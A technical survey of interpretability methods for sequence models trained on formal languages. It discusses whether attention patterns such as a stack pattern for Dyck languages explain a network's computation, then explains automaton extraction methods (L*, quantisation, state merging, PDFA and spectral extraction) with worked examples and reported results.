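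Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected that Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained networks with all attention weights fixed at equal values. On one news-sorting task, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The network hardly needs attention for such a task, so shuffling the weights proves little.

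Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the original weights were useful by giving them to a simpler classifier that sees each word without its context. On the diabetes records, this classifier scored 0.75 with the LSTM's weights, 0.70 with weights it learned itself, 0.50 with adversarial weights and 0.40 with equal ones, so the LSTM's attention had evidently picked out informative words. But they also managed to train whole networks to make the same predictions as the original while attending differently. On film reviews, one such network scored 0.906 and the original scored 0.902, although the distance between their attention patterns was more than half the maximum possible.

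Both studies therefore found that different patterns can support the same predictions. Their conclusions differed partly because "explanation" has two meanings. A plausible explanation gives a sensible account of a prediction, and there can be more than one. A faithful explanation describes how the network reached the prediction. Finding out which grammar a network follows requires a faithful explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) adds that other methods are designed to rank input words by importance, so there is no particular reason to use attention for that purpose.

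### A stack in the second layer

These studies had no independent standard for where a network should attend. Formal languages provide one. In a bracket language, for example, the next legal closing bracket depends only on the top of the stack.

In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) trained two-layer transformers with four heads per layer on balanced strings of up to 50 symbols, with no separate limit on depth. The network had to mark all the legal next brackets at every position, and a string counted as correct only if every position was right. They trained two versions of the network, one with an extra starting symbol before each string and one without.

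With the starting symbol, attention in the second layer was almost all-or-nothing. Opening brackets attended to themselves, and closing brackets attended to the bracket left on top of the stack after their matching opening bracket was removed. In `[()`, for example, the final `)` attends to `[`, which requires the next closing bracket to be square. When no bracket remained open, the network attended to the starting symbol, which seemed to mark an empty stack.

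Ebrahimi and colleagues called a network compatible with a stack on a given string if, for every closing bracket that leaves another bracket open, at least one attention head gives the most weight to the new top of the stack. The network with a starting symbol was fully compatible at the training lengths and largely compatible at longer ones. On strings of 76 to 100 symbols with two bracket types, it got 93.3% right, compared with 14.5% for the network without a starting symbol. Among the networks with a starting symbol, compatibility and accuracy correlated at about 0.9 or higher across lengths from 50 to 100.

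But the network without a starting symbol was also almost perfect on strings of 40 to 50 symbols, and its compatibility on Dyck-2 was close to zero. It could evidently predict the brackets correctly without the stack pattern, at least on short strings. It failed badly on longer ones, so it was reasonable to suspect that it had learned a shortcut and that the stack pattern was a sign of a real solution.

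The following year, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, proved that a transformer with this pattern can generate any depth-bounded Dyck language. Their design has two layers. In the first, a head attends equally to every position so far and averages a value of +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. At position i the result is the depth divided by i. The rest of the layer converts it into a point on a circle,

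**d** = (cos θ, sin θ), with θ = arctan(d / (D + 2 − d)),

where d is the current depth and D the maximum. Two positions at the same depth get the same point, so the dot product of their points is exactly 1, and at different depths it is smaller. In the second layer, position i gives position j the score

20D² (**d**<sub>i</sub> · **d**<sub>j</sub>) + 2o<sub>j</sub> + j/n,

where o<sub>j</sub> is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one, and n is the length of the string. The first term selects positions at the right depth, the second prefers opening brackets among them, and the last picks the most recent. For the final symbol of `[()` in Dyck-(2,2), the scores of the three brackets are 82.3, 74.2 and 81.0. The head puts all its weight on the highest score, so it attends to `[`, the stack top.

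Yao and colleagues proposed this design to explain the earlier observations. They also trained transformers on strings of up to 700 symbols from Dyck-(8,10). With the position encoded as a single number, two-layer networks remained almost perfect at closing brackets in strings of up to 1,400 symbols. This shows that training can find good solutions, but not that it finds this particular design.

The same paper contains another design with different attention. It uses D + 1 layers, and at each layer every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched brackets on either side. Matching pairs cancel, starting with the innermost, which amounts to repeatedly deleting adjacent pairs. (*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a step-by-step version for one type of bracket and a maximum depth of two.) This design is for a recogniser that can look ahead as well as back, so it would need changes to work in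 a next-symbol predictor. Still, it shows that attending to the stack top is not the only way to handle nesting.

### The balance condition

By 2021 the stack interpretation had an observed pattern, a correlation with accuracy and a proof that the pattern suffices, but no argument that a network needs the pattern. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues worked out what a two-layer transformer needs, which is much less than that pattern.

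They assume what they call a minimal first layer, whose output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and depth. The first layer of Yao and colleagues' design is an example. The assumption is strong, but it makes the second layer easier to interpret because it removes all information irrelevant to the grammar. If many attention patterns work in this restricted class of models, they also work in any larger class that contains it.

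Let s(q, x) be the score that the second layer gives to a bracket x when the current symbol is a closing bracket q. Let o and c be an opening bracket and the closing bracket that matches it. The balance condition is that for every such pair, and for any two closing brackets q and q′,

s(q, o) − s(q, c) = s(q′, o) − s(q′, c).

A head may attend more to an opening bracket than to its matching closing bracket, or the reverse, but the size of the difference must not depend on which closing bracket the head is attending from. The condition doesn't require the head to attend more to the top of the stack than to anything else.

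To see why it is necessary, consider the vector that each earlier bracket adds to the head's output. Up to a common factor, bracket x contributes exp(s(q, x)) v(x), where v(x) is its value vector. The common factor doesn't matter, because a step called layer normalisation then rescales the total to a fixed length. A matched pair therefore contributes

m = exp(s(q, o)) v(o) + exp(s(q, c)) v(c).

Wen and colleagues then use an idea from the pumping lemma, a standard tool for proving that a language isn't regular, which relies on repeating part of a string as often as one likes. Take the prefixes `[()` and `(()`, and insert β further copies of `()` just after the first bracket. However large β is, the next closing bracket must still be square after the first prefix and round after the second. But if A is the combined contribution of the original symbols, the second layer's normalised output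 is

(A + βm) / ‖A + βm‖,

which approaches m/‖m‖ as β grows. The outer bracket affects only A, so its influence disappears, and the network ends up making the same prediction for both prefixes. The only escape is for m to be zero, so that every matched pair cancels exactly.

If m is zero, then v(c) = −exp(s(q, o) − s(q, c)) v(o). The two value vectors don't depend on q, so the difference in the exponent can't depend on it either, and this is the balance condition. (The proof assumes that no bracket's value vector vanishes under normalisation.)

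Wen and colleagues also prove a converse. If the balance condition holds and the first-layer vectors are sufficiently distinct, some choice of values makes matched pairs cancel and each unmatched bracket contribute its own direction. The small network applied at each position after the second layer's attention can then compute the top of the stack and predict the next symbol.

No trained network has exactly zero loss at every length, so the proof also has an approximate version. If a network is close to optimal on strings of length N, the contribution of a matched pair, relative to that of a short prefix, can be at most a constant divided by N. The bound shrinks as N grows because a string of length N can contain about N/2 matched pairs, and their errors add up.

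### Why uniform attention is enough

The balance condition holds if every score is zero, since both sides of the equation are then zero. In that case, the head gives equal weight to all positions and averages their values. Its attention pattern is the same for every string of a given length, whether or not the brackets match.

The stack is nevertheless in the average. In Dyck-(2,2), let r₁ and s₁ be the values of an open round and an open square bracket at depth 1, and r₂ and s₂ the values at depth 2, with all four vectors at right angles to each other. Give each closing bracket the negative of its partner's value. Before the division by the number of positions, the totals for four prefixes are:

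| Prefix | Total of the values | Brackets open |
|---|---|---|
| `(()` | r₁ + r₂ − r₂ = r₁ | round |
| `[()` | s₁ + r₂ − r₂ = s₁ | square |
| `((` | r₁ + r₂ | round inside round |
| `[(` | s₁ + r₂ | round inside square |

Averaging shortens these vectors as the string grows, but layer normalisation restores their length. A linear probe on this output could recover the complete stack, while someone who looked only at the attention pattern would conclude that the head did not track the grammar.

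The first layer can also use uniform attention. It averages +1 for opening brackets and −1 for closing ones, and separately averages a marker for the starting symbol. After n symbols, these two averages are depth/(n + 1) and 1/(n + 1), and their ratio is the depth. Without the starting symbol, `(` and `((` would have identical averages. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) also proves that a starting symbol and a ban on looking ahead let a transformer compute depth without any encoding of position. The starting symbol is therefore useful for more than marking an empty stack, which might explain part of the improvement Ebrahimi and colleagues saw.

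Wen and colleagues tested the idea by fixing all attention to be uniform and training the rest of the network. These networks reached more than 99% accuracy, so training can produce this solution.

However, the construction depends on the order of operations within a layer. Wen and colleagues normalise the head's output and then add the vector that entered the layer. They also discuss adding the vector before normalising, which they describe as the standard order in GPT models. In that order, the average still shrinks as the string grows but the added vector doesn't, so normalisation can no longer scale the average back up. Their proof that balance is sufficient at every length then fails, although a similar balance condition remains necessary. Uniform attention is therefore a general solution for their architecture, but they don't establish this for every transformer.

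### Single weight matrices

An alternative to reading attention patterns is to inspect the weight matrices that produce them, and Wen and colleagues also have a theorem about these. It covers any transformer with L layers whose weight matrices are not too large. With high probability, a wider random transformer with 4L layers can be made to closely approximate it by setting some of the random weights to zero, a step called pruning.

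The approximation uses some of the random network's layers for computation and prunes the rest so that they pass their input through almost unchanged. These idle layers can be anywhere in the network. So for any weight matrix in the random network, two pruned networks can compute different functions but be impossible to tell apart by inspecting that matrix alone, because it is identical in both.

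This extends the argument from attention to weights, and from bracket languages to any function a transformer can compute. It is weaker evidence about real networks than the balance condition, because people don't usually make models by pruning random ones. A matrix in a trained network may well be informative, but the theorem shows that this isn't guaranteed.

### What trained networks do

Training might still favour the stack pattern even though other patterns would work. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 symbols from Dyck-(2,4). All the networks scored at least 97% on predicting a final closing bracket from the symbols before it. The second layer's attention patterns varied with the random starting weights, learning rate and position encoding, and most did not look like a stack.

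"Most" is a judgement from looking at the patterns, because they did not report how many were stack-like. What they measured was how much the patterns differ from each other. For two networks, they added up the squared differences between all the attention weights on the same string, and they averaged the result over 40 random initialisations:

| Network | Average variation |
|---|---|
| Standard, with position encoding | 2.20 |
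| Standard, without position encoding | 2.27 |
| Minimal first layer, with one vector per type and depth | 0.24 |
| Purely random attention patterns | 2.85 |

Wen and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that different initialisations lead to very different attention. The comparison with random patterns needs care because a score near 2.85 could come from diffuse patterns that differ at every step or from sharp ones that rarely differ. If two networks each put all their weight on a single position, and those positions differ at one step, that step alone adds 2 to the variation. Networks can also score higher than random patterns. In further experiments, the third layer of three-layer networks had a variation of about 24, compared with 3.33 for random patterns.

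In the setting that the theorem covers (third row), networks with different starting weights learned similar patterns. Most of the variety came from changing the learning rate or the form of the first layer's output. So although the theorem permits many patterns, a fixed training procedure may still produce only a narrow range of them, which need not be stack-like.

These experiments show that a transformer that learns a Dyck language won't necessarily develop the stack pattern. They don't directly contradict those of Ebrahimi and colleagues, who used larger networks and longer strings, and counted a network as compatible if any of four heads pointed to the right bracket.

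Wen and colleagues also used the balance condition to improve the networks. A correct network should make the same predictions for a string whether or not a block of matched brackets precedes it, so they added a training penalty for any difference between the two sets of predictions. They tested the networks on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, around 16 times the training length. Ordinary training had left large violations of balance, and networks with larger violations were less accurate on these long strings. The penalty reduced the violations and improved accuracy.

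This is some evidence that balance matters in practice, and balance is a better guide to length generalisation than whether the pattern looks like a stack. But the penalty directly trains the network to ignore matched brackets, which is most of what long strings require, so the improvement doesn't prove that balance in the second layer caused it. When Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with unfinished strings, the correlation between balance and accuracy disappeared, although the penalty still helped.

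### Tidy patterns that do nothing

An orderly attention pattern can mislead as well. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues trained transformers to copy a bracket string, which doesn't require knowing which brackets match. A four-layer network reached more than 96% accuracy, and several of its layers had patterns that seemed meaningful, such as attending only to closing brackets. These patterns were unrelated to copying. A transformer adds each layer's input to its output, so the symbol at each position can reach the end of the network without attention.

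A pattern that describes the network on ordinary strings may not describe it on unusual ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) replaced the second layer's attention with simplified versions in two-layer transformers trained on Dyck-(20,10). The simplified networks matched the originals fairly well on strings like those in training. On strings with new structures, the originals still generalised almost perfectly, but the simplified networks deviated considerably from them. Someone who had studied only the simplified attention would have underestimated what the original networks had learned.

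### From one component to the whole network

Wen and colleagues' results show that the procedure of a whole network can't be inferred from the appearance of a single attention pattern or weight matrix. The same is true of larger transformers, because their additional layers can pass their input on and leave a two-layer solution intact. The result therefore applies to the heads that Clark and colleagues found in BERT, and to reports of attention to phrase boundaries in networks trained on larger context-free grammars. Such patterns may be real and useful, but they don't establish on their own that the network computes its answers from them.

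Transformers may still be understandable when their attention patterns are uninformative. The uniform solution for Dyck-(2,2) has such a pattern, but a researcher who also examined the value vectors would find that matching brackets have opposite values. Together with the normalisation and the final prediction step, this fully explains how the network tracks its stack. Wen and colleagues explicitly exempt this kind of analysis, which follows a computation through several components, from their criticism. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports a group of heads that handles nested brackets in a network trained on natural language, but leaves open how the group relates to the algorithms that theorists have constructed.

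Attention maps remain useful for describing a head that other evidence has already singled out. *SMELT* (2026) studied transformers that pass their input through the same block of layers twice. The researchers removed each head in the block in turn to find the one whose removal most damaged the model's predictions on a bracket-completion task, then examined that head's attention. On the first pass, the head attended mainly to the token at the start of the text and to nearby positions. On the second pass, its attention to the starting token nearly vanished.

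Removing a head shows that it matters, but not whether the reason is where it attends. Attention knockout tests this more directly by blocking the weight on a chosen position, such as the stack top in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, and checking whether the prediction changes.

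## The case for extracting an automaton

Probes and attention patterns each describe only the part of a network that the researcher chooses to examine, whereas automaton extraction describes the network's behaviour as a whole. The researcher builds a DFA that accepts the same, or nearly the same, strings as the network and studies the DFA instead.

### What a complete automaton allows

A DFA accepts or rejects every string, whatever its length, so a program can compare it exactly with the target language. The program runs the extracted DFA and the true one side by side from their start states and records every pair of states they can reach on the same string. If a pair has one accepting and one rejecting state, the two automata disagree on the string that led there. If there is no such pair, they recognise the same language. Automata with eight and ten states have at most 80 pairs, so the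 search is quick even though it covers infinitely many strings.

The same search can check a single requirement, such as that the automaton accepts nothing nested more than two deep. Testing strings on the network can't establish this. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every string up to the chosen length. Four brackets can form about 1.5 trillion strings of up to 20 symbols.

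Extraction also needs only the alphabet and the network's outputs, so researchers don't have to guess which variables are relevant. If a network trained on Dyck-(2,2) gives different outputs for `((` and `[(` when the same string follows both, an accurate DFA must have separate states for them, even if no one thought to label the outer bracket. The DFA also includes the dead state, because the method tests illegal strings as well as legal ones. If the network follows the wrong rules, the DFA should contain those rules.

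All this depends on the DFA matching the network, which is the hard part.

### The L* algorithm

The best-known way to learn a DFA by asking questions is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It assumes the learner can ask a teacher whether a given string is in the language (a membership query) and whether a proposed DFA is correct (an equivalence query). If the proposed DFA is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample, which is a string the DFA misclassifies.

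L* is a practical version of the Myhill-Nerode test. Since nobody can try every continuation, it keeps a finite list of them, called test words, and extends the list when it proves too short. It also keeps a list of prefixes, called access words, each of which leads to a different state of the proposed DFA. A table records, for each prefix u and test word e, whether the string ue is in the language.

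The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Fill in a row for every access word, and for every access word extended by one symbol.
2. If the row of an extended word matches no access word's row, it must lead to a new state, so make it an access word and return to step 1. When every extended word has a match, the table is closed.
3. Build a DFA with one state per access word. From the state of u, the symbol a leads to the access word whose row matches that of ua. A state accepts if its access word is in the language.
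4. Make an equivalence query. If the teacher returns a counterexample, use it to find a new test word and go back to step 1.

### A worked example

Take the language `(01)*`, which contains the empty string, `01`, `0101` and so on. L* starts with the empty string, written ε, as both its only access word and its only test word. The teacher accepts ε and rejects `0` and `1`. No access word has a rejecting row yet, so `0` becomes an access word. Its extensions are `00`, which the teacher rejects, and `01`, which it accepts. The table is now closed:

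| Prefix | Kind | In the language? | Matching access word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | access word | yes | ε |
| `0` | access word | no | `0` |
| `1` | extension | no | `0` |
| `00` | extension | no | `0` |
| `01` | extension | yes | ε |

This gives a two-state DFA. The accepting start state moves to the rejecting state on either symbol. The rejecting state stays where it is on `0` and returns to the start on `1`. The DFA correctly accepts `01` but also accepts `11`, so the teacher returns `11` as a counterexample.

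The error comes from treating `1` as equivalent to `0`. To find it, L* replaces the first part of the counterexample with the access word that supposedly leads to the same state. Replacing the first `1` in `11` with `0` gives `01`, which is in the language although `11` isn't. The remaining symbol, `1`, therefore distinguishes the two prefixes, and it becomes the second test word:

| Prefix | Kind | Followed by nothing | Followed by `1` |
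|---|---|---|---|
| ε | access word | yes | no |
| `0` | access word | no | yes |
| `1` | new access word | no | no |
| `00` | extension | no | no |
| `01` | extension | yes | no |
| `10` | extension | no | no |
| `11` | extension | no | no |

The old rejecting state has split in two because a `1` completes a legal string after `0`, but nothing does after `1`. The row of `1` matches that of no earlier access word, so `1` becomes the third access word, and the rows of its extensions `10` and `11` both match its own. The resulting DFA is the correct minimal automaton, with a start state, a state that requires a `1` next, and a dead state. L* needed the answers for 11 different strings and made two equivalence queries.

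Versions of L* differ in how they use a counterexample. The original adds the counterexample and its prefixes as access words. It then finds that `0` and `1` have equal rows while `01` and `11` do not, which leads to the same test word. *Learning Weighted Automata over Principal Ideal Domains* (2019) uses a variant that adds every suffix of the counterexample as a test word. In this example, the variant would also add a column for `11`, but that column would contain only "no" and so would not distinguish any rows.

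L* always finishes if the language is regular. Access words with different rows belong to different Myhill-Nerode classes, so no proposed DFA can have more states than the true one, and each counterexample forces at least one new state. If the true DFA has n states, L* therefore needs at most n equivalence queries. For Dyck-(2,2), eight access words and seven test words are enough, where the test words are the empty string and the six sequences that each close one of the non-empty stacks. The final table has 33 rows and 231 entries.

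If the language isn't regular, no DFA recognizes it. *Efficient Learning of Weak Deterministic Büchi Automata* (2025) notes that L* would never terminate on a language that requires a stack.

### Dividing up the hidden states

The first methods for extracting automata from recurrent networks did not use queries. They relied on the idea that a trained network's hidden states form clusters, one or more for each DFA state. *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, 1992) used networks in which each input symbol has its own matrix for updating the hidden state, much as each symbol of a DFA has its own set of transitions.

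In 1996, Omlin and Giles quantised the hidden space, cutting it into cells by dividing the range of every number in the hidden state into q equal intervals. Starting from the cell that contains the network's initial state, their algorithm feeds in each symbol, notes which cell the network moves to, and repeats this from each new cell. The cells become the states of a DFA, and the first hidden state to reach a cell determines whether the cell accepts and where its transitions lead.

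A hidden state of two numbers with q = 3 gives only nine cells, while one of 50 numbers with q = 2 gives 2<sup>50</sup>, or about a quadrillion. If q is too small, hidden states that behave differently share a cell and the DFA makes mistakes. Different values of q can also yield different automata from the same network, so the researcher needs a rule for choosing between them.

Clustering avoids dividing up regions that the network never visits. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) describes the usual procedure, which is to run the network on many strings, group the hidden states with an algorithm such as k-means, and count the transitions between groups. But k-means requires the number of groups in advance. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) explains that if this number is too small, different states are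 forced into one group, and the same symbol then seems to lead from that group to several others. If there are fewer groups than states in the true DFA, the extraction cannot be correct.

Most of these studies used the Tomita languages, seven regular languages over two symbols that Masaru Tomita introduced in 1982. The second, `(10)*`, is the worked example with the symbols swapped. None of the seven needs more than five states, so they are a very easy test for a method meant to reveal unknown grammars. Even so, *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) found that extraction was less successful on the more complex languages for most types of recurrent network.

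### The network as teacher

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) proposes using the trained network as the teacher for L*. The network can easily answer membership queries by classifying the string, but equivalence queries are difficult because it cannot evaluate a DFA.

The method answers L*'s equivalence queries using a second, rougher model of the network, built by dividing the hidden space into cells. Unlike Omlin and Giles's method, it starts with a single cell and splits a cell only when a specific string shows that it is too coarse. The method explores the cells and the DFA from L* in parallel. Sometimes two strings reach the same cell but different states of the DFA. The DFA from L* is always minimal, so some continuation must distinguish these two states. The method appends this continuation to both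 strings and runs them through the network. If the network and the DFA classify either extended string differently, that string is a counterexample. If their classifications match on both, the DFA was right to separate the original strings, and the method splits the cell.

In the earlier example of the two-state DFA for `(01)*`, suppose the network recognises the language correctly. At first, ε and `0` share a cell but lead to different DFA states. The network accepts ε and rejects `0`, as the DFA does, so the method splits the cell. If the hidden states after `0` and `1` now lie in different cells, the search continues to `11` and finds the counterexample. If they share a cell, the search follows only the continuations of `0`, so it never reaches `11` and the method accepts the wrong DFA.

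To make this kind of mistake less likely, Weiss and colleagues used a much finer first split, along the ten dimensions in which the hidden states differed most. They also gave the teacher one accepted and one rejected string to check every time. These precautions are sensible but don't guarantee a correct result, because the DFA and the cells can agree with each other without either agreeing with the network.

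The method guarantees that every counterexample is real, because the network has classified it. Every state of the DFA is therefore needed to reproduce answers the network actually gave. By contrast, an extraction that divides the hidden space in advance may add complexity only because the division is bad.

A simpler alternative is to answer equivalence queries by random sampling, as Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine did in 2018. If a DFA disagrees with the network on more than 0.1% of strings from some distribution, the chance that it passes m independent tests is at most 0.999<sup>m</sup>, which falls below 1% after about 4,600 tests. A run with several equivalence queries needs more tests, because each query is another chance to accept a bad DFA. Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) had already discussed this use of sampling. The bound applies only to the distribution the strings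 are drawn from, and gives little assurance about rare strings.

### Tomita languages and misclassified strings

Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer network on each Tomita language, with a hidden state of 100 numbers in each layer. Their method recovered the correct DFA from all seven networks in under two seconds each. They also trained networks on random languages with ten states and three symbols. The extracted DFAs agreed with these networks on at least 99.8% of test strings, even at length 1,000. In a larger set of 54 random languages, 36 extractions recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on. In one case, the method stopped at a two-state automaton that described the network poorly.

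Even with only two intervals per dimension, quantisation failed to extract a complete DFA within 1,000 seconds from the networks trained on ten-state languages. The partial DFAs often had more than 60,000 states. They were usually accurate on the strings they covered, but they covered almost no strings of length 1,000.

A harder test used the language of balanced round brackets with any of the 26 letters in between. The training strings had brackets up to 11 deep, and the networks classified all of them correctly. With no depth limit this language isn't regular, so L* can only approximate it with a series of DFAs. Each DFA was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. After 400 seconds, the method had reached depth 8 on both networks it was tried on. With random sampling, L* reached only depth 2 on one and depth 3 on the other. In a later talk, *Formal Abstractions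 of Neural Sequence Models*, Weiss (2021) gave an example in which using the cells produced nine counterexamples, the slowest in 14 seconds. Random sampling found only three, and the last took 231.5 seconds.

Short, deeply nested strings are rare among random ones, which probably explains most of the difference. Access to hidden states helps the search find them. Random sampling is slower but simpler, and it does not need that access.

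One of the last counterexamples from the first network was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted. The network had made no errors on more than 44,000 training strings, and random sampling had not found this string. The extracted DFA was almost correct for balanced brackets, and its errors reflected peculiarities of the training strings.

The clearest failures came from a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. It scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the extraction produced seven new counterexamples to its own proposed DFAs. Weiss and colleagues compared them with the rules for addresses and found that three were errors by the network, which had accepted `25.net`, `5x.nem` and `2hs.net` without an @ sign. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds, apart from the one supplied at the start.

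In this case, the extraction failed. The last DFA had 134 states and classified the training strings with close to chance accuracy. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small DFA. But anyone can confirm the three errors by running the strings through the network, so they remain valid even though the DFA is useless as a description. They also show that the perfect test score was weak evidence of what the network had learned, at least with test strings generated in the same way as the training ones.

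### State merging

L* builds its DFA from the network's answers and uses the hidden states only to help find counterexamples. A correct DFA from L* therefore supports the claim about behaviour more directly than the claim about states. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) proposes a method that uses hidden states and doesn't need equivalence queries.

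They first build a tree with one state for every prefix in a small sample of strings. The network labels each prefix as accepted or rejected, and each state keeps the network's hidden state for that prefix. The tree reproduces the sample but can't accept anything new. They then merge two states if they have the same label and their hidden states point in nearly the same direction, which requires

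cos(h<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>j</sub>) > 1 − κ,

where κ is a small threshold. The merged state keeps the transitions of both. Finally, a standard algorithm reduces the result to the smallest DFA that recognises the same language.

The string `010` alone shows how this works for `(01)*`. The tree is a chain of four states, for ε, `0`, `01` and `010`. If the hidden state after `01` is close to the initial one, the states for `01` and ε merge. If `010` also merges with `0`, the chain becomes a loop that accepts every string in the language. A missing transition means rejection, so no dead state is necessary.

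The extracted automaton depends on the threshold κ. On the second Tomita language, a κ of 0.5 merged too many states and left an automaton that accepted only the empty string. A κ of 0.01 gave a correct automaton with many redundant states, which the last step removed. Merrill and Tsilivis justify the small value with an idealised network, which real networks only approximate, where every number in the hidden state is either 1 or −1. If the hidden state has 100 numbers, as in their networks, two states that differ in one number have a cosine of 0.98, so a cutoff of 0.99 keeps them apart.

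With 300 sampled strings, state merging found the correct DFA for the first six Tomita languages in all five runs. For the seventh, it succeeded in three of the five, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. K-means also succeeded on the first six but scored only 57% on the seventh, which is close to guessing. The seventh language is therefore the only evidence here that state merging is better.

The networks all reached 100% accuracy on held-out strings within one or two passes through the training data, but Merrill and Tsilivis kept training for more than 20. On the sixth Tomita language, they needed far fewer strings to extract a correct DFA after 20 passes than after two, although the network was equally accurate at both points. For the first six languages, the number of states left after merging but before the final reduction also tended to fall as training continued, with some sudden increases.

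Further training thus seems to compress the hidden space by moving hidden states that represent the same DFA state closer together. Merrill and Tsilivis speculate that this happens because the weights keep growing, which pushes the numbers in the hidden state towards 1 and −1 and leaves fewer distinct combinations. The count depends on a fixed threshold, so it measures how tightly the hidden states cluster rather than how many states the network needs.

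Still, the result shows that two networks with the same perfect accuracy can differ in how closely their hidden states resemble a DFA. Membership queries can't detect this difference, because both networks produce the same outputs.

### Automata with probabilities

A researcher can extract a DFA for a language model's truncated support, but the DFA loses the difference between a next symbol with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.1. A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) preserves this difference because each state has a probability distribution over next symbols, including an end-of-string symbol.

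L* must be modified to learn a PDFA from a neural network. A recurrent network may give a slightly different distribution after every prefix, so every prefix would seem to need its own state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, solved this with a tolerance t. Two rows of the table count as equal if no entry differs by more than t. Each entry is the probability of a test word's last symbol, given everything before it. Using the probability of the whole string would make all long strings look alike, because that probability shrinks towards zero as the string grows.

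The algorithm also checks whether prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after each possible next symbol. In Dyck-(2,2), `((` and `[(` may have nearly equal rows at first but not after one more `)`, so the algorithm adds a two-symbol test word that separates them.

Equality within the tolerance t isn't transitive. With t = 0.1, a probability of 0.30 counts as equal to 0.38, and 0.38 counts as equal to 0.46, but 0.30 doesn't count as equal to 0.46. The algorithm therefore groups prefixes so that every pair in a group is within the tolerance, then splits any group whose members lead to different groups when the same symbol is added.

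Dividing the range of probabilities into fixed intervals would avoid this problem, and Franz Mayr and colleagues based a method on this type of equivalence in 2023. But two almost equal probabilities, such as 0.299 and 0.301, can fall into different intervals.

The tolerance also affects how much the PDFA can reveal. On one language from the SPiCe sequence-prediction competition, a tolerance of 0.1 produced a PDFA with a single state, whose most likely next symbol differed from the network's in 37.6% of cases. With a tolerance of 0.05 and no minimum probability for new prefixes and test words, the PDFA had 152 states and the error fell to 9.3%. The one-state PDFA had passed its equivalence query, so a PDFA can pass merely because the tolerance is too loose.

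No tolerance is necessary if the teacher's answers are exact and the language has a finite deterministic automaton. *An L* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (2024) gives a version of L* in which a membership query returns the string's exact weight. A trained network's language will rarely have a finite deterministic automaton.

### Spectral extraction

Spectral extraction finds an automaton through linear algebra, without equivalence queries. It produces a weighted automaton, which computes a number for every string by multiplying matrices:

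f(x<sub>1</sub> … x<sub>n</sub>) = α W<sub>x<sub>1</sub></sub> … W<sub>x<sub>n</sub></sub> β.

Here α is a row vector for the start, β is a column vector for the end, and each symbol has a matrix W. A DFA is the special case in which α selects the start state, each row of every W contains a single 1, and β marks the accepting states.

The method starts from a Hankel matrix, whose entry for prefix p and suffix s is f(ps). This is the L* table with numbers in place of yes and no. If the matrix for all prefixes and suffixes has rank r, the smallest weighted automaton for f has exactly r states. The researcher fills in a finite part of the matrix, H, by querying the network, and fills in a similar matrix H<sub>a</sub> with entries f(pas) for each symbol a. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions that account for most of H. If V contains the best k of these directions as columns,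 the automaton is

α = H<sub>ε</sub>V, β = (HV)<sup>+</sup>h<sub>ε</sub>, W<sub>a</sub> = (HV)<sup>+</sup>H<sub>a</sub>V,

where H<sub>ε</sub> is the row for the empty prefix, h<sub>ε</sub> is the column for the empty suffix, and <sup>+</sup> denotes the pseudoinverse, a form of inverse that exists for every matrix.

For `(01)*`, let f be 1 for strings in the language and 0 for all others. With the prefixes ε and `0` and the suffixes ε and `1`, H is the identity matrix, so V can be the identity too. The automaton is then

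α = (1, 0), β = (1, 0)<sup>T</sup>, W<sub>0</sub> = [0 1; 0 0], W<sub>1</sub> = [0 0; 1 0],

with semicolons separating the rows. For `01`, multiplying α by W<sub>0</sub> gives (0, 1), W<sub>1</sub> turns this into (1, 0), and β gives 1. For `11`, the first multiplication already gives (0, 0), so the result is 0. Two states are enough where the DFA needed three, because the zero vector does the work of the dead state.

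However, the result is harder to read, because a weighted automaton can be in a mixture of states and some of its weights may be negative. Weiss and colleagues point out that it may not define a probability distribution even when the network does. Filling in the matrix can also take a lot of computation. If the researcher uses all strings of up to five symbols over four brackets as prefixes and suffixes, H has about 1.9 million entries, and with strings of up to ten symbols it has about two trillion. Agarwal and colleagues, who propose this method as a step in converting transformers to weighted automata, name the exponential amount of computation as the main obstacle and have not yet tried the method on real transformers. In practice, researchers use a selection of prefixes and suffixes.

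Weiss and colleagues compared their PDFA method with spectral extraction and with n-grams, which predict the next symbol from the last few. They applied all three to LSTM networks. The figures give the share of predictions in which the extracted model's most likely next symbol differed from the network's:

| Training language | PDFA from L* | Spectral | Best n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle through nine states | 0% | 0% | 12.9% |
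| Parity of 0s and 1s | 0% | 0% | 18.9% |
| SPiCe 2, small and synthetic | 8.0% | 26.3% | 27.8% |
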